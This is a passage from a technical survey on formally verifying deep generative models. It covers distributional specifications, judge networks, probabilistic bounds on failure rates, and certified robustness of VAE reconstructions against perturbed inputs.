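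ψ(output distribution) ≤ 0 for every input distribution in a set P₀.

Here ψ is a functional, a rule that assigns one number to a whole distribution. A chance constraint is the special case where, in each input distribution in P₀, one request x is fixed and z is drawn from the Gaussian, and ψ is the failure probability minus ε.

Other choices of ψ express different requirements. Setting ψ to the mean of |r(20, z) − 20|, minus 1, limits the average error to one metre. This limit allows rare large errors, since a generator that is exactly right in 99% of images and wrong by 50 metres in the rest has an average error of half a metre. Setting ψ to a minimum variance minus the actual variance of the paint's brightness requires variety in the paint, which rules out the generator with only one car.

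The set P₀ is useful when the exact latent distribution is unknown. In a latent diffusion system, for example, the decoder's input comes from another network, and P₀ could contain every distribution within certain limits. Berrada and colleagues caution that the guarantee depends on modelling this uncertainty accurately. Their method also requires every input distribution to be bounded, so a Gaussian would have to be truncated. ψ can formally be almost anything, but they prove that their method can in principle give exact answers only when ψ is the average of some function of the output.

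#### Group proportions

Suppose half of the real photographs of cars at 20 metres show night scenes. A specification can require the generator to match that share to within five percentage points:

|P[f(20, z) shows a night scene] − 0.5| ≤ 0.05.

Proving that a model generates each group at its target share requires both an upper and a lower bound on the probability of generating that group. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) calls this requirement matching generative odds when the target shares come from real data, and equalized generative odds when all groups must be equally common. Most work on fairness in generative models uses one of these two definitions.

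Vérine and colleagues proved that a generator can meet both requirements and still model one group much worse than another. In their simplest example, the data are single numbers, split into negative and positive groups. They compared models that all had the right proportions and the same overall distance, 1, from the target distribution. In one model the distances for the two groups were almost equal, while in another they were 0.02 and 1.98. Similarly, a car generator could produce exactly 50% night scenes, but with every night scene dark and smeared. Vérine and colleagues therefore propose also requiring that the distance between real and generated images be similar for every group.

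#### Coverage and mode collapse

Mode collapse means that the generator leaves out part of the variety in the real data. *PacGAN* (2017) defines it with two numbers. For a real distribution P and a generated distribution Q, there is (ε, δ)-mode collapse if some set of images S has

P(S) ≥ δ and Q(S) ≤ ε, with ε < δ.

If 20% of real vehicles at 20 metres are vans but only 1% of generated ones are, the generator has (0.01, 0.2)-mode collapse. The same paper uses the term "mode augmentation" for the reverse case, in which the generator produces far too many vans.

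Proving that there is no mode collapse would mean checking every possible set S, and under the strict definition such a proof is hopeless for most GANs. The images these GANs can generate form a surface of zero volume. If real images have an ordinary probability density, almost none of them lie exactly on that surface. When S is everything off the surface, P(S) = 1 and Q(S) = 0, which is the worst possible collapse regardless of how good the generated images look.

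Recall, a standard measure of coverage, has the same problem. Vérine and colleagues define it as the probability that a real image is one the generator can produce, and that probability is zero for such a GAN. In practice, evaluators estimate looser versions of recall from samples.

A usable specification names the groups of outputs that matter, for example by requiring that at least 15% of generated vehicles be vans. This is an ordinary lower bound on a probability, but checking it requires a way to recognise vans. The generator could also stop producing a group that nobody thought to name and still meet the specification.

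#### Distance to a reference distribution

The most ambitious requirement is that the generated distribution Q be close to a reference distribution P:

D(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

One choice for D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between P(S) and Q(S) over all sets S. If it is at most 0.05, no group's share can be wrong by more than five percentage points. The same bound would cover properties that have no formula, such as whether an image shows a car. Every photograph in the reference distribution shows a car, so at most 5% of the generated images could fail to show one.

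If real images have a density, the total variation distance takes its maximum value of 1 for a GAN whose images form a surface of zero volume. Total variation is one of the f-divergences, which compare the density p of real images with the density q of generated images by averaging a function of p(y)/q(y) over generated images y. Such a GAN has no density q. Other distances behave better in this case but don't control the probability of every set.

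Developers usually use practical scores computed from samples instead. *Position* (2025) tested the existing measures of fidelity and diversity with simple sanity checks that had precise criteria for passing, and every measure failed many of them. A proved bound on such a score would have the same weaknesses as the score. Another difficulty is that the reference distribution is known only through samples, and tests based on samples give statistical confidence, not proof. Closeness to the training data also doesn't rule out that the model copied it.

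### Properties that have no formula

So far we have assumed that the judge is correct, but we have no mathematical definition of "looks like a car" to check it against, just as we have none for recognising a cat. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, argue that most desirable properties of vision systems also lack such a definition. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, add that if someone had a pixel-by-pixel formula for stop signs, they could use it to program a detector without machine learning.

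Xie and colleagues' solution is to put a trained network into the specification. For the car, let g be a network that outputs a positive score when it detects a car. The specification is then

g(f(20, z)) > 0 for every z in Z.

Xie and colleagues wrote down the constraints for all the networks together and gave them to Marabou, an existing solver whose core needed no substantial changes.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on small classifiers, not on generators. One specification required that whenever the judge recognised a particular digit or traffic sign, a separately trained classifier did too. For the digits, the solver found a counterexample in every query that it finished. For the traffic signs, it proved the specification every time, which they attribute to the low resolution of the images. A specification of this form also holds if the judge never recognises anything, so a proof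 means little until someone has checked that the judge works.

#### The circularity

A proof that uses a judge network establishes only that two networks agree, and both can be wrong. For the car, the errors add up as follows:

|true distance − request| ≤ |true distance − estimate| + |estimate − request|.

The verifier bounds only the last term, so a wrong picture can pass if the generator's and the judge's errors offset each other. The judge's error can also make a proof fail when the picture is right, for example if the generator correctly draws the car at 20 metres but the judge estimates 25.

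High accuracy on a test set does not solve this problem, because accuracy is an average over real photographs, while the specification covers every generated image in a region, including images unlike any in the test set. The check may also be too narrow. In the benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the discriminator also outputs a score for how real the image looks, but the specification ignores it, so a smear with no recognisable car would satisfy the specification if the estimate were right.

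*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) measured how classifier errors affect estimates of group proportions in generated images. It compared the results of automatic classifiers with human labels for about 9,000 images from each of two GANs. One classifier was about 97% accurate, yet its estimate of a group's share had a relative error of 4.98%. With other classifiers and attributes, the error reached 17.13%. Some improvements in fairness reported in earlier work were smaller than these errors.

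The error can be much worse for a small group. Suppose 10% of generated images show night scenes and the judge labels both day and night correctly 97% of the time. It would label 0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 12.4% of the images as night scenes, because it mislabels more day scenes than night scenes. A verifier could correctly prove that the judge labels between 12% and 13% of images as night scenes, even though the true share is 10%. Teo and colleagues correct for the classifier's known error rates, which reduced the 4.98% error to 0.62%. But people have to measure those error rates on samples, so a certificate that used the correction would not rest on proof alone.

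#### Is agreement between two networks still worth proving?

Mirman and colleagues point out that one can trust the judge and verify the generator, trust the generator and verify the judge, or trust neither and verify that they are consistent. A proof of consistency is informative because it would be misleading only if both networks made matching errors. Such errors are unlikely to occur by chance across a whole latent region if the networks were trained separately.

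A counterexample from the verifier can be more useful than a successful proof because it provides a specific image to inspect. At least one of the networks is wrong on that image, and a person can look at it to see which.

Agreement between the networks is stronger evidence when they are more independent. Xie and colleagues recommend training the judge on different data and preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators could supply reference judges. A GAN's own discriminator is a poor choice because the generator can learn to exploit its mistakes during training. Even separate training doesn't help with errors common to both networks' training data. If the distance labels on every available photograph were 10% too low, both networks would learn the same error and still agree.

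Chance constraints offer a partial way out, since the probability of a bad image is at most

P[the judge rejects the image] + P[the judge accepts a bad image].

A verifier can bound the fraction of generated images that the judge rejects. People can estimate the fraction of accepted images that are bad by labelling a random sample of them. If the verifier proves a bound of 1% and the labels support a bound of 2%, then at most 3% of generated images are bad, with the same statistical confidence as the 2% bound. This method can't establish a claim about every z in a region, because no finite number of labels can show that the judge is right everywhere in it.

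The table lists what people must trust for each property, besides the verifier. If a property needs a judge, a proof can only establish the property as that judge measures it.

| Property | What one must trust | Does a proof method exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Every z in a region gives an acceptable output | The judge, unless a formula on the outputs is enough | Yes, for small regions |
| Chance constraint | The latent distribution and any judge | Yes, for small networks |
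| Limit on an average over the outputs | The set of input distributions and any judge | Yes, if the inputs are bounded |
| Agreement with the request | The judge | Yes, for small ranges of x and z |
| Smooth or monotone response | The judge, unless one measures the change in pixels | Yes in principle, by verifying copies of the network together |
| Disentanglement | A judge for each attribute | Yes, along a chosen line in latent space |
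| Group proportions | The judge that assigns groups, and the target shares | Yes in principle, from upper and lower bounds on a probability |
| Coverage of a named group | The judge that recognises the group, and its real share | Yes in principle, from a lower bound on a probability |
| Coverage of every possible group | The reference distribution | No |
| Small distance to the real distribution | The reference samples and the choice of distance | No general method |
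| "Looks like a car" | The judge, completely | Only for agreement with the judge |

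## How can the probability of a bad output be bounded?

Verifying a chance constraint means proving that a generator produces a bad output with probability at most ε. Dvijotham and colleagues proved this by replacing the network with a linear function of the latent variable z that never underestimates how bad an output is. A linear function of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so a standard formula gives the probability that it exceeds a threshold. Most later methods instead divide the input space into pieces and add up the probabilities of those where they can prove that the outputs are all good or all bad.

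### From a network to a Gaussian tail

Take a conditional generator with two hidden layers:

- a₁ = W₀x + Vz + b₀
- a₂ = W₁h(a₁) + b₁
- y = W₂h(a₂) + b₂

As before, x is the request and z is the latent variable. The function h applies ReLU to every coordinate. Deeper networks have more lines like the one for a₂. The output is bad exactly when the score s = cᵀy + d is at least 0.

The derivation first restricts z to a box and x to a box X. Bound propagation then gives ranges for a₁ and a₂ that hold for every z and x in those boxes.

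Next, the method drops the equations for a₁ and a₂ and lets both vectors take any values in their ranges. In exchange, it adds two penalties to the score:

λ₀ᵀ(W₀x + Vz + b₀ − a₁) + λ₁ᵀ(W₁h(a₁) + b₁ − a₂).

The vectors λ₀ and λ₁ are Lagrange multipliers, and any choice of them is allowed. For the values that the network really computes, both brackets are zero, so the penalised score equals s. The largest penalised score over all x, a₁ and a₂ in their ranges is therefore at least s. This maximum is the Lagrangian dual, G(λ, z). Collecting the terms for each variable gives

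G(λ, z) = (Vᵀλ₀)ᵀz + max over x of λ₀ᵀW₀x + max over a₁ of [λ₁ᵀW₁h(a₁) − λ₀ᵀa₁] + max over a₂ of [cᵀW₂h(a₂) − λ₁ᵀa₂] + constants.

Each maximum is easy to compute because h acts on one coordinate at a time. For a ReLU, it is enough to compare the two ends of the coordinate's range and zero. The variable z appears only in the leading term, since the ranges depend on the box but not on where z lies inside it. All the other terms add up to one number, g(λ). Writing ν₀ for Vᵀλ₀,

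G(λ, z) = g(λ) + ν₀ᵀz.

The product ν₀ᵀz is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖ν₀‖, the length of the vector ν₀. An output can be bad only if G is at least 0 or if z lies outside the box, where the ranges no longer apply. Adding the probabilities of these two events gives Theorem 1 of Dvijotham and colleagues:

P[cᵀf(x, z) + d ≥ 0] ≤ ½ erfc(−g(λ) / (√2‖ν₀‖)) + P[z outside the box]

for every x in X, every λ and every box. The expression ½ erfc(t/√2) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds t.

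Suppose there are two latent dimensions, ‖ν₀‖ = 1, g(λ) = −3, and the box runs from −4 to 4 in each dimension. A standard Gaussian exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, and z falls outside the box with probability 0.00013. The bound is the sum of these, about 0.0015, which proves a chance constraint with ε = 0.01 but not one with ε = 0.001.

A larger box leaves out less probability but widens the ranges of a₁ and a₂. A box of ±3 leaves out 0.0054 of the probability, so the bound could never fall below that. A box of ±5 leaves out almost nothing, but if the wider ranges raised g(λ) from −3 to −2.5, the Gaussian tail alone would grow to 0.0062. The trade-off is harder with more latent dimensions, because with 100 of them the ±4 box leaves out 0.6%.

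### How loose can the bound be?

If the network had no nonlinear functions, the right multipliers would make the dual exact, and the only error would come from the probability outside the box. ReLUs that can change state inside the box cause the rest of the error. Consider a one-pixel generator f(z) = ReLU(z) whose output is bad when it reaches 3. The true probability of a bad output is 0.135%. With a box of ±4, the best multiplier is ½, and the dual becomes

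G = −3 + z/2 + max over a in [−4, 4] of [ReLU(a) − a/2] = z/2 − 1.

This is at least 0 whenever z ≥ 2, so the bound is about 2.3%, or 17 times the true probability.

A better box removes nearly all of this error. If the box runs from −4 to 2.99, no z inside it gives a bad output, and a multiplier of 0 is enough to prove it. The bound is then the probability that z falls outside the box, about 0.14%. For this reason, Dvijotham and colleagues optimise the box and the multipliers together by gradient descent. The problem isn't convex, so the search may miss the best values. The bound would then be looser but still valid, because the theorem holds for any values. With many latent variables, the bad region will rarely line up so neatly with one side of a box.

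The bound is also loose because the method proves more than the chance constraint requires. G doesn't depend on x, because the dual already accounts for the worst request in X. If any request in X gives a bad output at some z in the box, then G is at least 0 at that z. The theorem therefore bounds the probability that z fails for at least one request in X, which is the stricter of the two orders of quantifiers. In the earlier example, where every z fails at exactly one distance, the bound over the full set of distances would be 100%. Dividing X into small intervals and running the method on each one reduces this looseness.

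### The neural process experiment

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on a neural process, a model that receives a few known points of a curve and generates random complete curves that fit them. Its decoder, f(x, z), takes a position x along the curve and a variable z that determines which curve the model generates, and it had three hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. They trained the model on cumulative probability curves of beta distributions, which are distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1, and then gave it some points from a curve it had not seen.

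They set ε to 0.01 and divided the positions into intervals of width 0.02. For each interval, they searched for the smallest a for which they could prove that the curve stays below a with probability at least 99%, and the largest b for which they could prove that it stays above b with the same probability. Both numbers rose from left to right, as expected for a cumulative curve.

The proof concerns the height of the curve in each interval. It doesn't show that the curves never decrease, because a curve can dip while staying between its limits. The experiment did not test the separate chance constraint for monotonicity. The model is also tiny, with 192 hidden neurons and a single output. Dvijotham and colleagues left conditional VAEs and GANs to future work.

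### Multipliers that are functions

In the dual above, each penalty is a linear function of the layer's values. Berrada and colleagues allow any function instead, and call the result a functional Lagrangian. Let c(y) be the quantity whose average we want to bound. For a chance constraint, c(y) is 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other. For any functions λ₁ and λ₂ of the hidden layers,

E[c(y)] = E[λ₁(a₁)] + E[λ₂(a₂) − λ₁(a₁)] + E[c(y) − λ₂(a₂)],

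because the added terms cancel. Since a₁ determines a₂, and a₂ determines y, the last two averages can't exceed their largest values over all possible a₁ and all possible a₂. Replacing them with those largest values gives an upper bound that one can compute layer by layer. If a layer is itself random, one averages over its randomness before taking the maximum.

The bound is tight if λ₂(a₂) is the value of c(y) that results from a₂, and λ₁(a₁) is the value that results from a₁. Both maxima are then zero, and only E[λ₁(a₁)] remains, which is the exact answer. However, λ₁ then contains the rest of the network, so computing its average is the original problem. In practice, researchers choose simpler functions and accept a looser bound. Berrada and colleagues show that linear functions reproduce a standard dual for deterministic networks, while quadratic functions can reproduce a semidefinite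 relaxation.

A small example shows how a linear multiplier can tighten a bound. A random number X₀ has mean 0 and variance 1 and always lies between −1 and 1. A second number X₁ comes from a Gaussian with mean X₀² and variance 1, truncated to the range from 0 to 1. The task is to bound the average of exp(−X₁). The range of X₁ alone gives a bound of 1, and a linear multiplier lowers it to about 0.37.

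The figure of 0.37 is wrong, although the method does improve the bound. The conditions on X₀ force X₀² to equal 1, and the calculation assumes that X₁ also averages 1. But truncating the Gaussian at 1 removes its upper half, which lowers the average of X₁ to 0.54. The same multiplier then gives a bound of 0.66. This is valid and fairly close to the exact answer of e^(−1/2), about 0.61, while 0.37 is too low to be an upper bound.

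The main experiments were on Bayesian networks and on dropout networks, which switch off random neurons each time they run. One task was to detect unfamiliar images even when someone had slightly altered them. Random guessing gets 50% on the usual score for this task. For the largest dropout network, bound propagation guaranteed a score of only 0%, while the functional Lagrangian guaranteed 29.5%. An attack reduced the network's actual score to 67.4%, so its worst-case score is between 29.5% and 67.4%.

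An experiment on an ordinary classifier with noisy inputs is more relevant to generators, whose randomness also enters at the input. Berrada and colleagues obtained a guaranteed score of 5.4% using only the range of the noise, 5.6% with linear multipliers, and 23.2% after adding an exponential term for the first layer. Linear multipliers use only the average of the noise, while the exponential term also captures how quickly large values become improbable. A generator's latent variable has mean zero and supplies all the variety in the outputs, so a method that used only the mean would discard nearly everything known about the variable.

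The method needs bounded distributions because the maxima could otherwise be infinite. In the Bayesian experiments, Berrada and colleagues truncated the Gaussian weights at three standard deviations. Truncating 100 latent variables in the same way would exclude 24% of the probability, which a chance constraint for the original generator would have to count as possible failures.

### Bounds from both sides

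If a specification allows 1% of outputs to be bad and the dual method gives an upper bound of 5%, we can't tell whether the generator violates the specification or the bound is just loose. A lower bound above 1% on the failure probability would prove a violation.

Boetius and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of a bad output by branch and bound, which splits the input space into pieces. The algorithm always works on the most probable undecided pieces. It adds a piece's probability to the lower bound if every output from that piece is bad, and subtracts it from the upper bound if every output is good. The pieces are boxes, so the Gaussian probability of each is the product of one probability per coordinate.

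The algorithm splits an unbounded coordinate at 0, then at ±1, ±2, ±4 and so on, until the probability left in the unbounded pieces is negligible, so it needs no truncation. If a two-ReLU network computes |z| for a standard Gaussian z, and an output is bad when it exceeds 1.6, the true probability of a bad output is 11.0%.

| Latest split | Proved lower bound | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
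| ±1 | 0% | 31.7% |
| ±2 | 4.6% | 31.7% |
| ±1.5 | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| ±1.75 | 8.0% | 13.4% |
| ±1.625 | 10.4% | 13.4% |

A specification that allowed 20% of outputs to be bad would be proved after the split at ±1.5, and one that allowed only 5% would be disproved after the split at ±1.75.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the method is sound, and that it is complete unless a probability exactly equals its threshold or the output has a positive probability of lying exactly on the boundary between good and bad. The second exception can occur in generators with ReLU outputs, because they often produce exact zeros, but a tiny change to the specification avoids it. The proofs don't account for rounding errors. The method can also combine several probabilities in one specification, so in principle it could verify that a generator produces members of a group in the right proportion.

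In one test, a verification method bounded how often a collision-avoidance network breaks a safety rule when its five inputs are uniformly distributed. After ten seconds, it had proved that the rate was between 0.17% and 2.92%, and after an hour, between 1.12% and 1.75%. A tool that counts violations exactly needed almost nine hours to find the true rate of 1.43%. On a fairness benchmark made from census data, the method solved problems with up to seven variables in under 30 minutes, but eight variables exceeded the one-hour limit.

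The number of neurons affected the running time much less. Networks with four input variables and up to 10,000 neurons took about as long as small ones. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks may not have learned anything more complicated, so the result may not hold for a large decoder.

#### Choosing better boxes

Li and colleagues try to split a box where good outputs turn into bad ones, instead of halving it. They sample points in the box and keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the limit. They then fit a regression tree, a series of yes-or-no splits that separates points with different outputs, and use its leaves as the new boxes. Linear bound propagation checks every leaf. The samples only guide the splitting, so an unlucky sample makes the method slower but not unsound.

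On nine collision-avoidance networks with Gaussian inputs, the gap between the method's upper and lower bounds was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after at most six and a half minutes. Plain branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of them. This comparison probably overstates the gain over the method of Boetius and colleagues, because plain branch and bound always halves the longest side of a box, while they estimate which split will help most.

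The results were much weaker for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, even though it had only 100 hidden neurons. The gaps ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. Li and colleagues stopped once each undecided box was improbable, but thousands of such boxes can still have a large total probability. They didn't run plain branch and bound on this controller because they considered nine inputs too many for that method.

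#### Following sets through the network

Another approach splits the inputs exactly where ReLUs change state. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a probabilistic star, or ProbStar, as the set of points m + Bα for which Aα ≤ q, where α is a Gaussian vector. The probability of the set is the probability that α satisfies those inequalities. A linear layer changes only m and B. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, the method splits the set in two and adds an inequality to each half. The network is linear on each final set, so the condition for a bad output is one more inequality.

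The exact version of this method keeps every set, while a faster version discards those whose probability is below a chosen limit. Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, compared the two on a collision-avoidance network:

| | Output sets | Time | Probability of a violation inside the input box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | 376,352 | 21 minutes | 0.0009% |
| Sets below 0.001% discarded | 4,874 | 4 minutes | 0.0004% to 5.4% |

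Discarding sets cut most of the computation time but raised the upper bound to almost 6,000 times the exact value, because any of the discarded sets might contain violations.

Even the exact version covers only a truncated Gaussian. The input box held 98.66% of the probability, which matches five inputs that each extend three standard deviations either side of the mean. For the full Gaussian, Tran and colleagues report a range for the probability of a bad output, with an upper end of 1.34%. Nearly all of that 1.34% is the probability that an input falls outside the box, where the method did not verify the outputs.

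An approach by Goubault and Putot gives guaranteed results for much more general kinds of uncertainty about the inputs. It might suit the decoder in a latent diffusion system, because the decoder's exact input distribution is unknown.

#### Splitting on ReLUs when there are many inputs

An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs, so cutting its input space into boxes is infeasible. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead splits on the signs of ReLU inputs, as the leading tools for ordinary verification do. Unlike a ProbStar method, it doesn't have to split on every ReLU. In each branch, it encloses the remaining ReLUs between linear bounds. These give a lower and an upper bound on the branch's failure probability, each equal to the probability that a Gaussian vector satisfies its own list of linear inequalities. Once no ReLU in a branch can change state, the two bounds coincide.

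They added Gaussian noise to each input and asked whether the network's answer would stay the same with probability at least 95%. The table gives the share of problems that each method settled within two minutes. PROVEN is an earlier method that uses a single set of linear bounds with no splitting, so it is the most similar to the 2018 dual.

| Networks | Random inputs | PROVEN | Splitting inputs | Splitting ReLUs in order |
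|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Handwritten digits, 2 hidden layers | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 hidden layers | 784 | 17% | 17% | 97% |

The input-splitting column shows the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, which is still the better choice for five inputs. PROVEN's drop from 70% to 17% suggests that the 2018 method would also perform poorly on deep decoders, since a single linear bound becomes looser with every layer.

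These results are less applicable to generators than they look, for two reasons. First, the pieces have slanted sides, and their exact Gaussian probabilities are slow to compute in many dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated them by random sampling, so their results hold with a statistical confidence, above 99.99% on nearly all problems, rather than as strict proofs. Second, the noise was very small. For the digits, a ball of radius 0.02 contained 99.7% of it, so many ReLUs could never change state. A generator's latent variable ranges over everything the generator can draw, so far more ReLUs change state.

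### What this means for VAEs and GANs

The published tests of these splitting methods cover classifiers, controllers and models that make decisions about people, but no VAE decoders or GANs. The closest model to a generator in this line of work is still the small neural process from 2018.

Existing tools may already be able to bound the failure probability of some generators. The contest's tools can prove properties of the five-input vehicle GANs over small boxes. A verifier could split the noise space into such boxes and add up the probabilities of the proved ones to get this bound. To cover a range of distances, it could require each box of noise values to be good for every distance in the range. As with the dual method, that would prove the stricter constraint, so short ranges would work best. The main uncertainty is whether the bounds would be tight enough for such large networks.

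For a generator with 100 latent variables, settling 99% of the probability would take about 10³⁰ boxes if a verifier could settle a box only when every latent variable had a fixed sign within it. A property that depends on only a few directions in the latent space would need far fewer boxes, but this can't be assumed in advance. Restricting the proof to a line segment between two latent codes avoids the problem by leaving a single random number, but a random draw of z almost never lands on the segment.

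## Can a VAE's reconstructions be certified against perturbed inputs?

A VAE that encodes and decodes an image should return roughly the original image, even if someone has slightly altered the input. This property is easier to specify than free generation because the original image is the correct answer, so the specification doesn't need another network to judge the output. It is also easier to prove because the encoder usually gives each image a narrow Gaussian, and the decoder has to reconstruct the image accurately only where that Gaussian puts most of its probability.

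Let y be the original image, y′ an altered version and g the decoder. If z comes from the Gaussian that the encoder outputs for y′, with mean μ(y′) and standard deviation σ(y′), the specification is

P[error(g(z), y) ≤ τ] ≥ 1 − δ for every y′ within a distance ρ of y.

The error is usually the mean squared error, which averages the squared difference in brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1) over all pixels. The requirement is a chance constraint in which y′ replaces the conditioning input and δ is the allowed failure probability. Because "for every y′" stands outside the probability, the guarantee covers an attacker who must choose the alteration before the model draws z.

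Some applications skip the random draw and decode μ(y′) directly. The encoder and decoder then form one deterministic network, which an ordinary verifier can check without any δ.

### What attacks on VAEs do

*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of attack. A latent-space attack starts from an image y and a target image t. It searches for a small alteration p that makes the encoder's Gaussian for y + p as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to its Gaussian for t. The decoder then produces something like the target. In one example, altering a handwritten 7 makes the VAE return a 2. A maximum-damage attack has no target and searches for the alteration that moves the reconstruction furthest from the reconstruction of the unaltered image. Either attack can matter outside the VAE, because developers have used VAEs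 to clean up inputs for classifiers and have fed their latent codes to other systems.

An attack shows that an error is possible but can't rule out a worse one. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on autoencoders are especially likely to miss the worst cases. These attacks follow the gradient of the damage with respect to the input, but some layers almost erase certain directions, which shrinks the gradient to nearly nothing. The attack then stalls, and the autoencoder looks more robust than it is. Ramanaik and colleagues designed an attack that compensates for this, and it did more damage.

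### Semidefinite bounds on the decoder

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, verified the decoder of a VAE trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They perturbed the latent code, not the image. For an image y, their specification is

‖g(z) − y‖² ≤ 40.97 for every z with |zᵢ − μᵢ(y)| ≤ α·σᵢ(y) in every coordinate i.

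The left-hand side adds up the squared errors of all the pixels, so the threshold corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.052. The threshold is the median squared distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit with a different label, so an error of that size could turn a typical digit into another one.

Squared error is hard to handle with methods that use linear bounds. The simplest workaround is to find a range for each pixel, square the largest error that range allows, and add up the squares, but this again ignores how the pixels vary together.

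Semidefinite relaxation handles squares and products directly, but standard solvers would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 neurons, roughly the size of this decoder. Dathathri and colleagues avoid ever storing the large matrix. They rescale every neuron's value to lie between −1 and 1, then add each ReLU constraint to the objective with a nonnegative multiplier, much as in the dual method for chance constraints. Since the constraints are quadratic, the result is a quadratic function of the vector a of all N neuron values:

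k(λ) + ½vᵀM(λ)v, where v = (1, a).

No entry of v is larger than 1 in size, so its squared length is at most N + 1. The expression therefore can't exceed

k(λ) + ½(N + 1)·max(0, largest eigenvalue of M(λ)).

The full method tightens this bound with one more multiplier per neuron. Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, so the search for better ones can stop at any time. An iterative method estimates the eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying M(λ) by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as running the network forwards and backwards. This estimate can be slightly too low, which would make the bound unsound, so Dathathri and colleagues compute the final eigenvalue with an exact method. For the VAE, this takes about two hours instead of 0.2 seconds.

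In a test on 100 digits, the semidefinite method proved the specification for half of them at α ≈ 0.5, while interval bounds proved half only at α ≈ 0.01. Up to α = 0.1, the share of digits that the semidefinite method certified closely matched the share that withstood attack, so few digits were left undecided. Each digit took up to seven hours. The result is more impressive because the decoder was trained normally, with nothing added to make it easier to verify.

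The proof does not establish the reconstruction property, because it covers no altered images and involves no probability. A Gaussian variable falls within half a standard deviation of its mean 38% of the time. If the 16 outputs of the encoder's last layer are the means and standard deviations of eight latent coordinates, all eight would fall inside the α = 0.5 box in only 0.05% of draws. To cover 95% of draws, α would have to be about 2.7, even for an unaltered image.

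### Limiting how far the network can stretch distances

Barrett and colleagues include the encoder and start from altered images. Their method relies on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this approach for classifiers, notes that any feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. Finding one small enough to be useful is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants is easy but usually gives a number far too large.

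Barrett and colleagues choose the constant before training. They keep each layer's weight matrix orthonormal, so that it can't stretch distances, and then multiply its output by a fixed factor. With three layers and a factor of 1.71 each, the whole network can stretch distances by a factor of at most 5. They also replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups, because ReLU networks can represent fewer functions than GroupSort networks under such limits.

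Their robustness property compares two reconstructions with each other. A VAE is (r, ε)-robust to an alteration p if

P[‖g(z′) − g(z)‖ ≤ r] > ε,

where z comes from the original image and z′ from the altered one, in independent draws. In this definition ε is the required probability of success, not of failure. As with other robustness properties, a network with a constant output satisfies it, so it has to be read alongside the ordinary reconstruction error. The (r, ε)-robustness margin is the size below which every alteration satisfies the inequality.

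The lower bound on the margin follows from a short argument. Let a be the Lipschitz constant of the decoder and b that of the encoder's mean, and suppose that σ is the same for every image. The reconstructions can differ by more than r only if the codes z and z′ differ by more than r/a. The difference between the codes has two parts:

- a shift in the mean, of length at most b‖p‖
- random noise with an average squared length of 2‖σ‖², which the proof replaces with the looser 4‖σ‖².

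Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average. Applied to the squared distance between the codes, it gives

P[‖g(z′) − g(z)‖ > r] ≤ a²(b²‖p‖² + 4‖σ‖²)/r².

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most 1 − ε and solving for ‖p‖ gives

margin ≥ √((1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b.

Barrett and colleagues derive another bound from the tail of the chi-squared distribution and use whichever is larger.

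The formula doesn't depend on the image, so the margin applies to every possible input, and developers can calculate it before they train the network. Xu and colleagues criticise the method for requiring a fixed latent variance, but only this global version has that requirement, and an upper limit on σ would also be enough. A version for individual images lets σ vary with the input if σ has a known Lipschitz constant too.

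The guarantees are weak in practice. The experiments used r = 8 and ε = 0.5 on small, fully connected networks. If a and b are both 5 and ‖σ‖ is 0.1, the formula gives a margin of 0.22. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an MNIST digit, changes each pixel by 0.008. Within the margin, the reconstruction may still move by a distance of 8. The square of that distance, 64, is greater than the squared distance of 40.97 between a typical digit and the nearest one with a different label. The guarantee also requires the reconstruction to stay within a distance of 8 only slightly more than half the time.

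Attacks suggested that the true margins were larger than the proved ones on every image tested. Barrett and colleagues think some of this gap may be unavoidable when a guarantee is made before training. They also found that Lipschitz constants were useful only between about 5 and 10. Below that range, the reconstructions became too poor, and above it, the VAE was no more robust than an ordinary one.

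More encoder noise (a larger σ) reduces the margin in the formula, but during training it also forces the decoder to give similar outputs for neighbouring codes. Camuto and Willetts (2022), in *Variational Autoencoders*, show that increasing the encoder's variance acts as a soft limit on the decoder's Lipschitz constant. This helps explain why noisier VAEs tend to resist attacks better, but a soft limit doesn't provide a proved value of *a* for the formula.

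### Replacing every reachable Gaussian with one box

CIVET, the method of Xu and colleagues, leaves the architecture unrestricted. It uses a single box to cover every Gaussian that an altered image can lead to:

1. Bound propagation through the encoder finds a range for each mean and each standard deviation, valid for every allowed y′.
2. The method chooses a box S in latent space that holds at least 1 − δ of the probability of every Gaussian in those ranges.
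3. Bound propagation through the decoder finds a number T that the error never exceeds for any z in S.

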